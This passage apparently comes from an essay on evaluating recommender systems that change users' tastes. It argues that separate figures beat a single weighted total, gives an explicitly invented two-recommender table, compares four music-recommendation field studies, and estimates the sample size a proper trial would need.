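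If an evaluation adds its measures into a single total, the choice of weights can decide which recommender wins. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the penalised long-run recommender wins when all measures have equal weight. If engagement counts five times as much as each of the other measures, the penalised next-pick recommender wins. If it counts seven times as much, the unpenalised recommender that pushed people towards 270° wins. No experiment can determine the right weight, so choosing one is a value judgement, and a single total hides that judgement.

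Separate figures leave that judgement visible. These are invented results for two recommenders:

| | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, users with steady tastes | 30% | 27% |
| Hit rate, users whose tastes drifted | 12% | 18% |
| Asked for help with a new taste, acquired it and still endorse it (10% in the comparison group) | 11% | 24% |
| Changed in a way they neither wanted beforehand nor endorse later | 2% | 5% |

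An ordinary held-out test would probably favour A, because most users' tastes hold steady over a short test. B helps far more people change as they wished, but it also harms more people. A company might therefore release B only to those who ask for it, an option that would not be apparent from a single total. The last row also keeps the protection intended by a fixed reference, since people's earlier wishes still count against a system that overrides them. With several figures, a company can advertise the best one, so it should commit in advance to the worst result it would accept in each row.

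Most of these steps have been tried only in part. Carroll and colleagues' forecasts have been tested on simulated users but not on real logs. Each of the field studies lacks something different.

| Study | People chose the change | Random comparison | Measured again after a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | No | With and without extra exploration | No |
| Porcaro and colleagues | No | More and less varied music | Yes, after four weeks |
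| Liang and Willemsen | Yes | Two kinds of first playlist | No |
| Nonnemaker and colleagues | Yes | Immediate and gradual routes | No |

None of the four studies had a group that received neither recommendations chosen for the study nor those from the service's usual system, and they mainly measured listening, liking, attitudes and predicted satisfaction rather than endorsement. A trial that combined the missing parts would be large by academic standards. It would need about 690 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in endorsed change from 10% to 15%. If it lost people at the rate Liang and Willemsen did, it would need about 920 in each group at the start. A streaming service could recruit that many in an afternoon, but it would have to wait several months for the results.
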